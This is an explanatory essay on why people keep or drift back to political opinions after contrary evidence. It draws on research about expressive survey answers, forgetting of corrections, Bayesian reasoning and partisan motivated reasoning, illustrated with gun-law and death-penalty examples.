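Farjam and Bravo ran their own test in July 2022 with 902 Americans. Some participants rated their agreement with a statement that US temperatures had risen drastically in the past century. They then estimated how much the average temperature in a randomly chosen state had risen between the 1950s and the 2010s, and could earn up to $2 for accuracy. Democrats agreed with the statement more than Republicans did, but their paid estimates did not differ.

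The other participants answered questions about race and crime. Republicans agreed more than Democrats that areas with larger Black populations have higher crime rates. Here the paid estimates of homicide rates in two states still differed by party. So some of the disagreement in surveys seems to be expressive, but some reflects real differences in belief, and the proportions depend on the subject.

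Even the temperature result is hard to interpret, because Farjam and Bravo changed the question as well as adding the money. Two people can agree that a state has warmed by two degrees but disagree about whether that is drastic. A group that made the same estimates without payment would have shown how much the money changed people's answers.

Another difficulty is that paying people, as in Stagnaro and Amsalem's experiment, gives them a reason to think harder as well as to be honest. Kim cites research in which people who could earn money for correct answers were less selective about which information they scrutinized. If payment improves people's reasoning, their unpaid answers may have been sincere but careless. In that case, when people say false things in an unpaid conversation about guns, they would often be mistaken rather than speaking to show support for their side.

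Researchers also can't pay people for a correct policy opinion, because there is no agreed answer to check it against, so these studies cover only factual beliefs. They still suggest another reason why the friend's studies might not change the man's opinion of the bill. If he said "it would do no good" only to show loyalty, he may be happy to concede the point in private, since his opinion of the bill never depended on it.

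### Self-affirmation as a test

*Self-affirmation* is based on the idea that if people reject facts to protect their identity, making them feel more secure should help them accept those facts. In the usual exercise, people choose a value, such as family or friendship, and write briefly about why it matters to them. Braman and colleagues cite the underlying theory that people may dismiss or distort information that threatens their self-worth. Someone who has just been reminded of what is good in their life should therefore feel less need to win an argument about guns.

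Early results were encouraging. Cohen, Aronson and Steele reported in *When Beliefs Yield to Evidence* (2000) that people were more persuaded by evidence against their views on the death penalty if they had first affirmed some other source of self-worth. If the effect holds, a few minutes of writing could help in disputes where facts often fail to change opinions.

Later attempts to use the self-affirmation exercise in politics mostly failed. *Self-Affirmation and Identity-Driven Political Behavior* (Lyons and colleagues, 2022) brought together studies by separate research teams, who had used different versions of the exercise and measured outcomes including policy opinions, factual beliefs, belief in conspiracy theories and feelings about the other party. The teams consistently found little effect. Those with disappointing results may have had more reason to join the project than those with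 positive ones, but so many failures with such different methods make it unlikely that the exercise reliably opens people's minds about politics.

This counts against the idea that people reject political facts mainly because the facts hurt their self-esteem. Kiil's Danish surveys also count against it, since people who could tolerate bad feelings were not clearly more willing to accept unwelcome facts. The explanation based on incentives is weakened much less, because writing about his family may make the man feel better about himself but doesn't change what his hunting friends would think if he supported the waiting period. A more direct test would ask gun owners to judge the same study, knowing either that their friends would see their answers or that nobody would.

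## The return to the earlier opinion over time

The man in the waiting-period example granted that the wait prevents suicides, but a week later he was again saying that it does no good. He never came to support the bill, so only his belief about the wait's effects had changed. Other people do change their opinion of a policy when they learn more, and some of them later return to their original opinion. The longest record of this comes from researchers testing a Supreme Court justice's prediction about the death penalty.

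### Marshall's prediction

In *Furman v. Georgia* (1972), the US Supreme Court struck down Georgia's system of capital punishment as cruel and unusual. The justices in the majority could not agree on one opinion, and Thurgood Marshall was among those who wrote their own. Marshall (1972) argued that a punishment is unconstitutional if the public finds it morally unacceptable. He gave polls little weight because "American citizens know almost nothing about capital punishment," and considered instead what people would think if they had all the available information.

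As he read the evidence, executions deter murder no better than life imprisonment does, and they cost more. He added that courts impose them mostly on poor people, discriminate by race and sometimes condemn the innocent. He thought the average citizen who knew all this would find the death penalty shocking and unjust.

Marshall recognized that people might want retribution whatever the facts about deterrence and cost. He dismissed this difficulty because he could not believe that Americans would knowingly support "purposeless vengeance." He was probably too confident, given how many supporters of the death penalty told Gallup they wanted "a life for a life."

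Researchers later drew three claims, called the Marshall hypotheses, from Marshall's opinion: Americans know little about the death penalty, learning about it turns people against it, and people who support it as retribution won't change their minds. The last claim is more pessimistic than Marshall's own view, since he expected most people to reject the death penalty even if they felt a desire for retribution.

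### Students before and after a class

Pollsters had asked death penalty supporters to imagine that they were wrong about deterrence. The criminologist Robert Bohm and his colleagues went further by studying students in college classes on the death penalty. The students read a textbook, heard lectures and a guest speaker, watched videos and held discussions. For *Knowledge and Death Penalty Opinion*, Bohm, Vogel and Maisto (1993) sent questionnaires to all 120 students about two to three years after the classes ended, and 88% replied.

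Students' opinions on general questions about the death penalty changed significantly during the class, but by the follow-up they had returned to near their starting point. Answers to questions about personal involvement, such as whether the student could take part in an execution, did not change significantly at any stage. The researchers also asked how far students agreed with 11 reasons for holding an opinion on the death penalty. Agreement changed during the class and then went back for seven of the reasons, changed and stayed changed for two, and hardly moved for the other two.

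Bohm and Vogel surveyed the students again more than ten years after the class (*More than ten years after*, 2004). Support for the death penalty had risen slightly since the first follow-up, and the answers about personal involvement still had not changed. Students' race was related to all of these opinions and to nine of the 11 reasons.

Race also seems to have affected how students responded to the class. *Educational Experiences and Death Penalty Opinions* (Bohm and Vogel, 1991) studied 105 Alabama undergraduates to find which parts of the course had changed students' minds. Black students changed more than white students did, mainly because of what they learned about racial discrimination and the possible execution of innocent people. Here too, facts had more effect when they concerned something people already cared about.

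Other classes had different results. *Knowledge And Death Penalty Opinion* (Lee, Bohm and Pazzani, 2014) compared students in a death penalty class with students in another criminal justice class over one semester. Supporters of the death penalty learned more about it but did not change their opinion. Lee and colleagues counted this as strong support for the claim about retribution, because supporters who scored high on a retribution scale did not change their opinion. But supporters who scored low didn't either, so views on retribution don't explain why supporters kept their opinion.

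In *Can Information Change Public Opinion?*, Cochran and Chamlin (2005) followed 70 Florida students through a six-week summer course. Students who learned more tended to change their views in the direction Marshall predicted, and those who believed in retribution changed as readily as the others. Neither study suggests that retributive supporters are harder to persuade than other supporters.

The results of a more recent study of 122 students at a small Catholic university in the Northeast were also closer to Marshall's view. The instructor taught both sides and tried to hide their own position. Average scores on a knowledge test rose from 49% to 64%, and opposition to the death penalty rose by 2.15 points on a scale from 11 to 55. That is about 5% of the scale's range, similar to the one-month effect of the gun control training. The researchers surveyed the students only on the first and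 last days of class, so the study can't show whether the change lasted.

One follow-up, *Attitudinal change among students in a capital punishment class* (Sandys, 1995), did find a lasting change. The 23 students recorded their opinions every week. By the end of the semester 65% opposed the death penalty, and a year later they had not gone back to their original views. A year may have been too short to see the return that Bohm and colleagues found after two or three. The students had also given presentations and led much of the discussion, and people who make an argument in their own words may be slower to abandon it.

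### What could explain the return

Most of these students had chosen a course on the death penalty, so they may have been more interested in the subject than other people, or more willing to reconsider. Sandys reduced this problem by listing the course only as "Issues in Criminal Justice." But with a group of only 23, the 65% figure has a margin of error of about 19 points.

Some students may never have changed their minds. A supporter who guesses that the teacher opposes the death penalty might tone down his answers on a form in class, then answer frankly two years later. The researchers would record a change and a return, even though his opinion had stayed the same. This could account for some of the rebound, but it doesn't easily explain why the change in agreement with two of the reasons lasted.

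Later events are harder to rule out as a cause. Bohm and colleagues sent their follow-up only to people who had taken the class, so they could not compare the former students with similar people who hadn't taken it. National support for the death penalty was rising in about those years, which may partly explain why the students' opinions moved back. This explanation works less well for the ten-year survey. That survey probably took place around 2000, when national support had fallen from its 1994 peak, yet the former students had become slightly more supportive.

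Chance is a poor explanation for the main result, because the average answers of more than 100 people shifted and then returned on several questions. Chance could easily account for the small rise after ten years, however. The return was probably real, at least in part, but the published summaries don't report how much the students still knew about the death penalty at the time of the later questionnaires. They could have forgotten the facts, or remembered them but stopped giving them much weight.

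### Forgetting that a claim was false

Swire-Thompson, Dobbs and colleagues (2022) measured forgetting directly in *Memory failure predicts belief regression after the correction of misinformation*. They asked 612 Americans how far they believed 16 true claims and 16 false ones, such as that mercury in vaccines can cause harm. About two thirds of the participants then read whether each claim was true, with an explanation and a reputable source. They rated their belief again immediately and a month later, and also said whether the researchers had told them each claim was true or false.

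The researchers calculated how much of a correction wore off:

share lost = (belief a month later − belief right after) / (belief before − belief right after)

Suppose the man's belief that waiting periods do no good falls from 8 to 2 on a ten-point scale when he sees the studies, then climbs back to 5 within a month. The share of the correction lost is (5 − 2) / (8 − 2), or one half. Among participants, 78% lost some but not all of the correction. About 10% ended up believing the false claims more than they had at the start, and 12% believed them even less after a month than right after the correction.

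The memory questions show where the returning belief came from. These are shares of all the ratings of false claims:

| | Right after the correction | A month later |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Believed the claim but remembered the researchers calling it false | 7.0% | 6.2% |
| Believed the claim and wrongly remembered them calling it true | 4.1% | 15.6% |
| Believed the claim and was unsure what they had said | 0.6% | 5.6% |
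| Believed the claim, in total | 11.7% | 27.4% |

All of the growth was in the second and third rows, among people who had lost track of what the researchers told them. The first row should have grown if people had gradually decided that the corrections were wrong, but it did not. Differences in memory accounted for about a third of the variation between people in how much of the correction they lost, or about two thirds after adjusting for measurement error.

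Part of this link could arise because people who have gone back to believing a claim guess that the researchers called it true. Half of the participants answered the memory questions before rating their belief and half afterward. The order made no difference, but that doesn't rule out such guessing. The claims were also fairly unemotional, and Swire-Thompson and colleagues caution that the results might differ for claims tied to people's worldviews.

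The effect of corrections on a politically charged subject fades too. During the COVID-19 pandemic, researchers showed Americans and Britons articles debunking four false claims, including that antibiotics can cure the disease. Belief in the claims fell by about 30% in the United States and 45% in Britain. In the next survey, some weeks later, the researchers detected no effect, and the American results rule out a remaining effect of more than about a quarter of the original. Showing people the articles again did not make the effect last longer.

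Forgetting may not be the whole explanation. *Time is the fire in which message effects burn* (Chae, Groeling and Song, 2026) reports two experiments with 6,983 people in which the effects of fact-checks largely disappeared within two weeks, but simple reminders made them last considerably longer. The research group's summary, *Longitudinal dynamics of fact-checking and misinformation correction* (2026), says that people haven't necessarily forgotten the truth, which may just no longer be "top of mind." A prompt to think about accuracy can help only if the person still has the correction in memory. But the summary says that some of the reminders pointed people back to the facts, which would also help someone who had forgotten them.

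### Remembering the fact and drifting back

People can also return to their earlier opinion while still knowing the fact that changed it. In *Knowledge Persists, Opinions Drift*, Dowling, Henderson and Miller (2020) gave people facts about the Affordable Care Act and surveyed them three times. Their factual beliefs became more accurate and mostly stayed that way. Their opinion of the law also changed at first, but typically returned to where it had been within a few weeks.

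Stagnaro and Amsalem found nearly the reverse. After a month, people had forgotten most of what they had learned about guns but had kept their small change of opinion. Evidently, either knowledge or a change of opinion can outlast the other.

The influence of party cues also fades quickly. According to *Estimating the persistence of party cue influence in a panel survey experiment*, learning where the parties stood on five policies changed people's opinions, but only about half of the effect remained three days later. The researchers designed the study so that people could not produce this result just by remembering and repeating their earlier answers.

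The small amount of evidence available suggests that political beliefs, once weakened, recover at about the same rate as other beliefs, even though people have more reason to want them back. In *Neural correlates of maintaining one's political beliefs in the face of counterevidence*, 40 people read arguments against things they believed while lying in a brain scanner. Their political beliefs weakened much less than their non-political ones, by an average of 0.31 points compared with 1.28. About seven weeks later, both kinds had regained roughly 40% of what they had lost. With so few people, the estimate is rough.

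### A running evaluation that outlives its reasons

Before he and Charles Taber studied how people judge unwelcome arguments, Milton Lodge proposed an explanation of how an opinion can outlast the reasons for it. When people learn something about a politician, they react at once, add the reaction to an overall feeling about that politician, and soon forget the details. Lodge called this overall feeling a running tally. When someone later asks for their opinion, they report the tally.

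Lodge, Steenbergen and Brau tested the idea in *The Responsive Voter* (1995) with 356 adults on Long Island. Participants rated policy positions and personal traits, then read a one-page fact sheet about two invented candidates for Congress. Interviewers phoned between one and 31 days later and reached 211 of them. More than half could not recall any issue either candidate had addressed. Half of the participants had answered at least 50 extra questions meant to make them think harder about the candidates, but even they remembered only about one of the 14 policy positions on average. Yet most people who had given an opinion at the start still knew which candidate they liked, and their opinions reflected what they had read.

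Lodge and colleagues think that people who have to explain such an opinion search their memory for anything that supports it. They produce a post-hoc justification for an opinion that may once have had good reasons behind it. The man in the waiting-period example could have formed his dislike of gun laws from specific cases he weighed sensibly at the time. If he has forgotten them, he will say "it would do no good" because it sounds right.

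The experiment was an easy case for the model, because the candidates didn't exist and participants heard nothing more about them. The man has been hearing about gun laws for years. Suppose his tally stands at -50, and the evening with his friend raises it by 6 to -44. If each complaint he hears about the bill lowers it by half a point, 12 complaints will bring it back to -50. He could return to his earlier opinion without forgetting or rejecting anything his friend told him.

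### Opinions made from whatever comes to mind

In *A Simple Theory of the Survey Response* (1992), the political scientists John Zaller and Stanley Feldman proposed that people usually have mixed thoughts about a political issue rather than a ready-made opinion, and answer a pollster from whichever thoughts come to mind first. This would explain why the same person often gives different answers a few months apart, and why small changes in a question's wording can affect answers so much.

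Suppose the man can think of eight objections to the waiting period and two points in its favor. If each objection counts as -1 and each favorable point as +1, his average is -0.6. His friend then gives him four more points in its favor. If asked his opinion that night, he might think of those four and one old objection, for an average of +0.6. A month later, after several hunting trips, he might think of four objections and one study, which puts him back at -0.6. He could still answer correctly if asked whether waiting periods prevent suicides, because the question would remind him of the studies. Dowling and colleagues found this pattern for the health care law.

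The two models make different predictions about what happens after he concedes the point:

| | Running evaluation | Whatever comes to mind |
| --- | --- | --- |
| He hears nothing more about guns | His opinion stays where the studies moved it, even if he forgets them. | His opinion drifts back as he stops thinking of the studies. |
| He returns to the same friends and media | Each new complaint about the bill lowers his evaluation again. | He thinks first of the objections he has heard most recently. |
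| His friend reminds him of the studies | Little changes, because he has already taken them into account. | He moves towards the bill again, at least for a while. |

On either model, hearing the same objections again is enough to bring him back to his old opinion, even if he doesn't fear that his friends will reject him. The sampling model also suggests that he might sincerely lean towards the bill when he talks to his friend and against it when he talks to the hunters.

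The reminder experiments favor the sampling model, although they measured factual beliefs rather than policy opinions. The results of the gun control training fit the running-evaluation model better, because people's opinions stayed changed after they had forgotten much of what they learned. People probably form opinions in both ways. In an experiment that simulated a campaign with several candidates, what voters remembered affected their choice in every condition, so a running evaluation alone could not explain the results.

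The sampling model may also fit gun owners poorly. Zaller later acknowledged that his account of public opinion had overlooked attitudes that are harder to shape, including those of issue publics, the groups of people who care intensely about one issue. A man who has argued about guns for years has more than a few loose thoughts about them. The model may describe his opinion of a ten-day wait reasonably well if he has never given that law much attention, but it may describe his opinion of gun control in general rather badly.

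What people choose to read also affects what comes to mind later. In most experiments, the researchers decide what participants see, but Druckman, Fein and Leeper (2012), in *A Source of Bias in Public Opinion Stability*, let people choose their own information about a health care policy over time. The first argument participants saw kept its influence, and they tended to reject later ones. If the man has been reading about gun laws for years, he may reject the friend's studies because they arrive late. But if waiting periods are new to him, he may hold on to the friend's account.

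## When keeping the opinion is reasonable

People can have good reasons for keeping an opinion after hearing evidence against it, so the man in the waiting-period example was not necessarily being unreasonable, though his friend could easily think he was. People who only want to know the truth could also do much of what psychologists attribute to motivated reasoning.

### How far one study should move a person

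Probability theory has a standard rule for revising a belief, called Bayes' rule. It is simplest when written with odds, meaning the probability that a claim is true divided by the probability that it is false:

odds after the evidence = likelihood ratio × odds before the evidence

The likelihood ratio is how many times likelier the evidence would be if the claim were true than if it were false.

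Suppose a woman thinks a gun law has a 0.2 probability of saving lives, which is odds of 0.2 / 0.8 = 0.25. She then reads a study in which deaths fell, and thinks this result is four times as likely if the law saves lives as if it doesn't. Her new odds are 4 × 0.25 = 1, a probability of 0.5. Her brother also starts at 0.2, but he trusts the source less and considers the result only 1.5 times as likely if the law saves lives. His new odds are 1.5 × 0.25 = 0.375, a probability of about 0.27.

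His lower ratio could come from ordinary doubt. Suppose a sound study would show a fall in deaths 80% of the time if the law works and 20% of the time if it doesn't, a ratio of 4. The brother thinks this study has only a one in three chance of being sound, and that otherwise its result is no better than a coin flip. He would then expect it to show a fall in deaths 60% of the time if the law works and 40% of the time if it doesn't, a ratio of 1.5.

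Both of them followed the rule, but she is now undecided and he still thinks the law probably doesn't work. He would need four independent studies like this one to raise his probability that it works above 0.5. If he suspects the studies share a fault, for example because most people who study guns dislike them, four wouldn't be enough.

Following the rule doesn't show that he was right to start at 0.2 or to distrust the source. If either judgment came from wishful thinking, he can do the arithmetic correctly and still end up with an unreasonable belief.

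### How the same evidence can drive people apart

Jern, Chang and Kemp (2014) showed in *Belief polarization is not always irrational* that two people can reason perfectly from the same evidence and still move in opposite directions. Psychologists have often taken such divergence as proof of irrationality. In one of the paper's examples, two spectators glance at an unfinished chess game between Smith and Jones and agree that white is winning. The spectator who thinks Smith is playing white concludes that Smith is the better player, while the one who thinks Smith is playing black concludes that Jones is.

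They applied the same idea to Lord, Ross and Lepper's death penalty experiment, in which both sides became more confident after reading two conflicting studies. Suppose one person believes that executions deter murder and another doubts it, and each thinks most experts disagree with them. Both also assume that if the experts are right, 90% of studies will reach the correct answer, but if the experts are wrong, their bias will make the results a coin flip. Working through Jern and colleagues' numbers gives these probabilities:

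| | Believer | Doubter |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Most experts think executions deter murder | 0.20 | 0.80 |
| Executions deter murder, before the studies | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| Executions deter murder, after one study on each side | 0.88 | 0.12 |

A split result is nearly three times as likely if the experts are wrong as if they are right, so both people come to trust the experts less. If the experts are wrong, the believer thinks executions probably do deter murder, while the doubter thinks they probably don't.

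This requires a third factor that affects the evidence, such as the experts' bias. If the result depended only on whether executions deter murder, and both people agreed on how it depended on that, they would have to move in the same direction. When a third factor is present, moving apart isn't rare. Jern and colleagues randomly generated many thousands of such situations, and two perfect reasoners moved apart in 5% to 12% of them.

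Jern and colleagues don't claim that the people in the death penalty experiment reasoned this way. Their model predicted most of the changes in belief, but it didn't predict that supporters who read the favorable study first would become slightly more confident after reading the unfavorable one.

They also ran an experiment with 417 people, using invented diseases. Participants saw how common four diseases were, judged which of two classes a patient's disease belonged to, and then saw two conflicting test results. In one version, one test pointed to a very common disease and the other to a very rare one, so a good reasoner should have dismissed the test pointing to the rare disease and become more certain. When reminded that the tests couldn't both be right, 43% of participants became more certain, compared with 22% in a version where the results should have canceled out. Without the reminder,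 participants most often became less certain. So people can polarize for good reasons, but many of the participants didn't reason this way, even though the diseases were invented so that nobody would have strong feelings about the answer.

### Losing an argument without being wrong

The man may also have reason not to change his mind just because his friend won the argument. The blogger Scott Alexander makes this case in *Epistemic Learned Helplessness*. When he was young, he read the pseudohistorian Immanuel Velikovsky and found him obviously correct. Then he read the rebuttals, which seemed just as obviously correct, and the replies to those, which did too. He then read other cranks, who were about as convincing as Velikovsky but contradicted one another. They couldn't all be right, so he concluded that he couldn't judge arguments about ancient history and decided to believe the professors.

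If a false argument would sound just as convincing to someone as a true one, the likelihood ratio in Bayes' rule is 1, and hearing the argument should not change their opinion. The chatbot experiment by Costello and colleagues suggests that this is a realistic concern, because the chatbots were not consistently better at talking people out of a conspiracy theory than into one.

Alexander thinks many people are right to refuse to be talked into strange beliefs, because otherwise any politician or con man could talk them into one. But he still trusts his own reasoning in most cases, and makes exceptions mainly for fields he knows little about that are notorious for misleading arguments. He also points out that if everyone refused to listen, nobody would discover that a basic belief was wrong.

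The man probably can't check a statistical analysis of suicides in states with waiting periods, so he has some excuse for not changing his mind immediately. He has less excuse for ignoring RAND's review. Alexander praises medicine for having institutions that sort through the many bad studies and tell doctors what to conclude, and RAND does similar work for gun laws. The man could still distrust RAND, but he would need a reason specific to RAND, beyond a general suspicion of clever arguments.

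### Experience that is hard to put into an argument

People also judge a new law by everything they have seen of similar laws. Alexander calls such background views *high-level generators of disagreement*. They keep two people disagreeing even after they have worked out exactly what they disagree about and agreed on the evidence. One of his examples is the feeling that people who own guns are free and have some control over their own future. Another is the expectation that a well-meant regulation will backfire, even if nobody can say how.

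Alexander suspects that these views usually caused the disagreement, and that many of the points people argue about are "kind of made-up justifications." This resembles Haidt's account of moral judgment, but he doesn't think the underlying views are mistakes. A person may have formed them from hundreds of cases, too many to recall or explain, and they can work like a prior in Bayes' rule. The man's "it would do no good" could be a poor summary of a lifetime of watching regulations fail.

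If so, one good study shouldn't change his view much, but many should. Alexander guesses that each piece of contrary evidence slightly weakens the general view, though he calls this "total conjecture." Suppose the man has tracked 20 new regulations and thinks two of them worked, so he gives the next one a 10% chance of working. If he accepts that it worked, his estimate for the one after rises to 3 out of 21, or 14%. After ten successes in a row, it would be 12 out of 30, or 40%.

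This works only if the brother in the earlier example keeps the small changes. He moved from 0.2 to 0.27 after one study. If he goes back to 0.2 before reading the next one, he can read a hundred studies and never get past 0.27. At each step he could say, correctly, that one study isn't enough to change his mind. Research on how opinions return to their starting point over time suggests this may be common, although forgetting is probably a bigger cause than stubbornness.

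Someone with a weak case can also say "I just have a feeling about these things." Alexander concedes that an honest appeal to experience can sound a lot like a bad argument, and thinks the difference is whether the person has gone through the evidence first. The man went through the evidence with his friend, at least for one evening, but he mentioned the state's proper role only after losing the argument about suicides.

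### Looking harder at unwelcome evidence

The philosopher Thomas Kelly (2008), in *Disagreement, Dogmatism, and Belief Polarization*, describes dogmatism as one of two ways of resisting evidence. A dogmatist who believes executions deter murder reasons that any study suggesting otherwise must be misleading, so he can ignore it. Kelly rejects this reasoning, partly because it makes a person's belief depend on the order in which he hears the evidence. If two equally reliable experts disagree, a dogmatist will side with whichever one he consulted first.

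Most people in the experiments on biased assimilation looked harder for flaws in unwelcome studies rather than ignoring them, and Kelly thinks this can be reasonable. Nobody has time to check everything, so it makes sense to focus on the most surprising results. Afterward, two people who started on opposite sides know different things, because each has found flaws the other never looked for.

According to Dorst, in *Rational Polarization* (2023), Kelly thinks this defense works only if people don't realize that they are being selective. Someone who does realize it shouldn't be impressed at finding flaws only in the studies he checked. Suppose the man puts the chance that waiting periods save lives at 0.2 and sees one study on each side. Half of all such studies have a hidden flaw that makes the result a coin flip, and sound studies are as reliable as in the earlier example. He checks the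 unwelcome study thoroughly and doesn't check the other one. This is where he ends up:

| How he treats the welcome study | He finds a flaw in the unwelcome study | He finds no flaw |
| --- | --- | --- |
| He assumes it is sound | 0.06 | 0.20 |
| He allows for an even chance that it is flawed too | 0.12 | 0.35 |

In the bottom row he can move either way, and the average of the two outcomes, weighted by how likely they are, is exactly 0.2. His search was one-sided, but he couldn't have predicted which way it would move him. In the top row he can't end up above 0.2, whatever he finds. The mistake is giving full credit to a study just because he didn't check it.

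### Whether a predictable change can be rational

Dorst sees a deeper problem, which is that people can often predict which way their beliefs will move. When Dorst left for a liberal university and a friend stayed in a conservative town, neither had a strong view on whether guns make people safer, but both could have guessed where they would end up. In a 2018 poll that Dorst cites, 89% of Republicans but only 29% of Democrats agreed that guns increase safety.

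Under standard Bayesian reasoning, a person who expects good evidence to make her more confident next year should be more confident now. So the accounts by Jern and colleagues and others explain how two people can move apart after seeing a particular piece of evidence, but not how people could predict this beforehand.

Dorst answers that some evidence is hard to interpret, and can be harder to interpret when it points one way than when it points the other. Suppose someone has to say whether a string of letters with gaps can be completed to make a word. If she finds a word, she knows the answer. If she doesn't, there may be no word or she may have missed it, so her confidence that there is a word should fall only a little. Her confidence will therefore tend to rise on average, even though searching was a sensible way to find out.

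In an experiment, Dorst showed people four strings, each chosen by a coin flip. For some participants, heads meant that the string could be completed, and for others tails did. After all four, the groups' average confidence that the coins had landed heads differed by between 16 and 27 percentage points. The gap was much smaller among people who saw marbles drawn from urns, evidence that was easier to interpret.

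Dorst thinks that searching a study for flaws is like searching for a word in a puzzle. Someone who finds a flaw knows to discount the study, but someone who finds none can't be sure they didn't miss one. People are also better at finding flaws in studies they disagree with, because they know the usual objections. So each time they have to choose which study to check, choosing the unwelcome one may be the best way to get at the truth. But over the years, these choices will predictably move them further from the other side.

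To get this result, Dorst has to relax the usual standard of rationality. The person must expect each step to make her more accurate on the question she cares about, but she may forget the details of her evidence between steps. Dorst accepts that some readers will reject this weaker standard, and that a person choosing a policy for her whole life would expect to do better by checking both sides equally.

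There is a strong objection to calling the final belief rational. In Dorst's idealized case, a woman who repeats the word search enough times will almost certainly become confident that most of the coins landed heads, whether or not they did. If she knows this, her confidence is no evidence about the coins. Dorst replies that she can't correct her confidence because she can't tell which of her many small judgments were too high. But she could still distrust their combined result. If the man knows he has spent ten years looking for flaws in one side's studies, he has a reason to be less sure of his overall view, even if he can defend every objection he made.

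The theory does have a practical use. Dorst cites experiments in which getting people to examine both sides equally reduced biased assimilation, but telling them to be unbiased didn't. The friend might do better to ask the man to look for flaws in a study he likes than to tell him to keep an open mind.

### Trusting one's own side

*How Partisanship Can Moderate the Influence of Communicated Information* (2024) argues that relying on people who share one's politics can be a good way to find the truth. A person who wants accurate information should look for sources who know the subject and don't want to mislead her. People on her side may have less reason to mislead her, especially about a subject the parties are fighting over. They may also know things that outsiders don't, and when they call a policy "better" they probably mean better by her standards.

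For the man, this argument works well on some questions and badly on others. His hunting friends probably know more than most researchers about what a ten-day wait would mean for a hunter, but they have no special knowledge of how many suicides it would prevent.

The article also discusses several objections. People can be exploited by their own side as well as by the other. In one experiment, participants preferred to rely on people who shared their politics even when classifying shapes, where politics should make no difference. There is also evidence that people often adopt their party's views instead of choosing a party that shares theirs. In Levendusky's study of people whose position on an issue no longer matched their party's, 53% changed their position and 28% changed party. That weakens the claim that people trust their party because it already agrees with them, though someone can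 change position on an issue without changing the values behind it.

The philosopher Daniel Williams argues in *The case for partisan motivated reasoning* (2023) that party loyalty biases people's beliefs, but he accepts that much of the usual evidence for this is weak. For example, Americans' beliefs about abortion predict their beliefs about climate change and the minimum wage, although the subjects have little to do with each other. Party loyalty could explain this, but so could differences in which sources people hear from and whom they trust.

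In his own theory, people who are attached to a party become something like its press secretaries. They want to argue for its interests and, without noticing, come to believe what would help them do that. He thinks this explains the evidence as a whole better than differences in information and trust do. He also points out that a belief can be useful to a person without being reasonable given the evidence. Kahan's calculation of what the man would lose by changing sides shows at most that he has something to gain by rejecting the studies, not that he is right to think they are wrong.

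### Why most experiments can't tell the difference

Williams and his critics can disagree about so much evidence because a wish and a prior belief often lead to the same behavior. Suppose two men start with a probability of 0.2 and read the study, which has a likelihood ratio of 4. One dislikes gun laws and looks for an excuse to discount the study, while the other has no feelings about gun laws but has learned to distrust this kind of study. If both treat the ratio as 1.5, both end at 0.27. A researcher who records only their beliefs before and after can't tell which man was looking for an excuse.

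Ben Tappin, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand have argued that this problem affects much of the research on politically motivated reasoning, and Andrew Little has examined it with formal models. It arises, for example, in an experiment by Kahan and colleagues, who asked people whether certain scientists with equally good credentials were experts on subjects such as gun control. People were more likely to say yes when the scientist agreed with their cultural group. They may have been protecting the group's view, but someone who is already fairly sure of an answer also has some reason to doubt the expertise of anyone who gives a different one.

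Assigning people at random to read one study or another doesn't solve the problem, because they bring their prior beliefs with them. Researchers need either a situation in which those beliefs make no difference or a group loyalty that comes without them.

### Experiments that separate wishes from prior beliefs

In *The Fake News Effect*, the economist Michael Thaler (2024) made prior beliefs irrelevant by asking people for their median estimate on a factual question, meaning the number they thought was equally likely to be too high or too low. A source then said the estimate was too high or too low, and people judged whether the source was truthful.

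Suppose a man's median estimate is that a law prevented 100 deaths, and a source says the true number is higher. An honest source would say this if the number is above 100, and a source that always lies would say it if the number is below 100. He thinks each has a 50% chance, so he should consider both kinds of source equally likely to send this message. It therefore gives him no evidence about whether the source is honest, whatever his politics or prior knowledge.

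Thaler found that people nevertheless trusted sources more when the message suited their politics, on subjects including crime, immigration, climate change and gun laws. He concluded that motivated reasoning helps explain why people are overconfident and polarize. But the test depends on people giving their real median. If a man who opposes gun laws gave 100 because it sounded moderate, but privately thought the number was nearer 50, he would have good reason to trust a source that said 100 was too high.

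Hubeny, Nahon and Gawronski (2026), in *Understanding Partisan Bias in Judgments of Misinformation*, took the other approach and created new loyalties. The Association for Psychological Science describes the study in *Is Information or Motivation to Blame for Partisan Beliefs?* The researchers gave more than 600 Americans a fake personality test and told them that the results put them on Team Spain, on Team Greece or on no team. In fact they had assigned the teams at random, so people on different teams knew equally much about the two countries on average. (Another summary, by ScienceUpFirst, gives 1,400 participants, which may include a further experiment.)

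Everyone then judged whether statements were true, such as that Spain has produced more Nobel Prize winners than Greece. The researchers separated how well people could tell true statements from false ones from how readily they accepted statements in general. These invented numbers for a member of Team Spain show the difference:

| | True statements accepted | False statements accepted |
| --- | --- | --- |
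| Flattering to Spain | 8 out of 10 | 4 out of 10 |
| Flattering to Greece | 6 out of 10 | 2 out of 10 |

He is equally good at telling true from false in both rows, but he needs less convincing when a statement flatters Spain. Hubeny and colleagues found this kind of bias. People more readily accepted statements that suited their team, even though they had been assigned to it at random.

Differences in knowledge can't explain this result. Another possible explanation is that people who think well of themselves infer that Spaniards probably have good qualities too, having just heard that they resemble them. That might make a claim about Spanish friendliness more believable, but it is a poor reason to believe one about Nobel Prizes. A more serious limit is that participants who were guessing had nothing to lose by favoring their team. They may have used that preference to break ties, which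 is a much weaker habit than rejecting a study they understand.

Together with Kim's experiments, in which randomly assigned hostility made people give less weight to unwelcome information, these results make it hard to argue that prior beliefs and trust explain everything. But they don't show how much of the real disagreement about guns comes from motives. Loyalty to a party is much stronger than loyalty to Team Spain, but people in different parties have also spent years hearing different things. In any particular argument, either motives or differences in prior beliefs and trust could usually explain the disagreement.

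### Signs that someone is being unreasonable

If the man thinks less of a study because of its result, that isn't a bad sign in itself. Even Lord, Ross and Lepper granted that people may reasonably think a study is worse when it contradicts what they have good reason to believe. Most people would want unusually good evidence before believing in a miracle or a herbal cure for cancer.

Applying a rule to only one side is a bad sign. If the man rejects the research on waiting periods because it compares states instead of assigning laws at random, he should also reject state comparisons that seem to show that carrying guns reduces crime. The friend could describe a study's method without giving the result and ask him whether it is good enough. If he approves of the method and then objects to it when he hears the result, his standard has changed with the conclusion. Even after approving of the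 method, he could reasonably suspect an error because the result is so surprising, but not claim that studies of that kind never prove anything.

Another sign is that every possible result makes him more confident. Jern and colleagues give the example of a gambler who becomes surer that a roulette wheel favors red whether the ball lands on red, black or green. No prior belief can justify that. With the numbers from the start of this section, a sound study that found no fall in deaths would lower the probability that the law works from 0.2 to about 0.06. Anyone who accepts that also has to accept that the same study would have raised it to 0.5 if it had found a fall. The man can't count a welcome result as support if he would have considered the same study worthless for finding the opposite.

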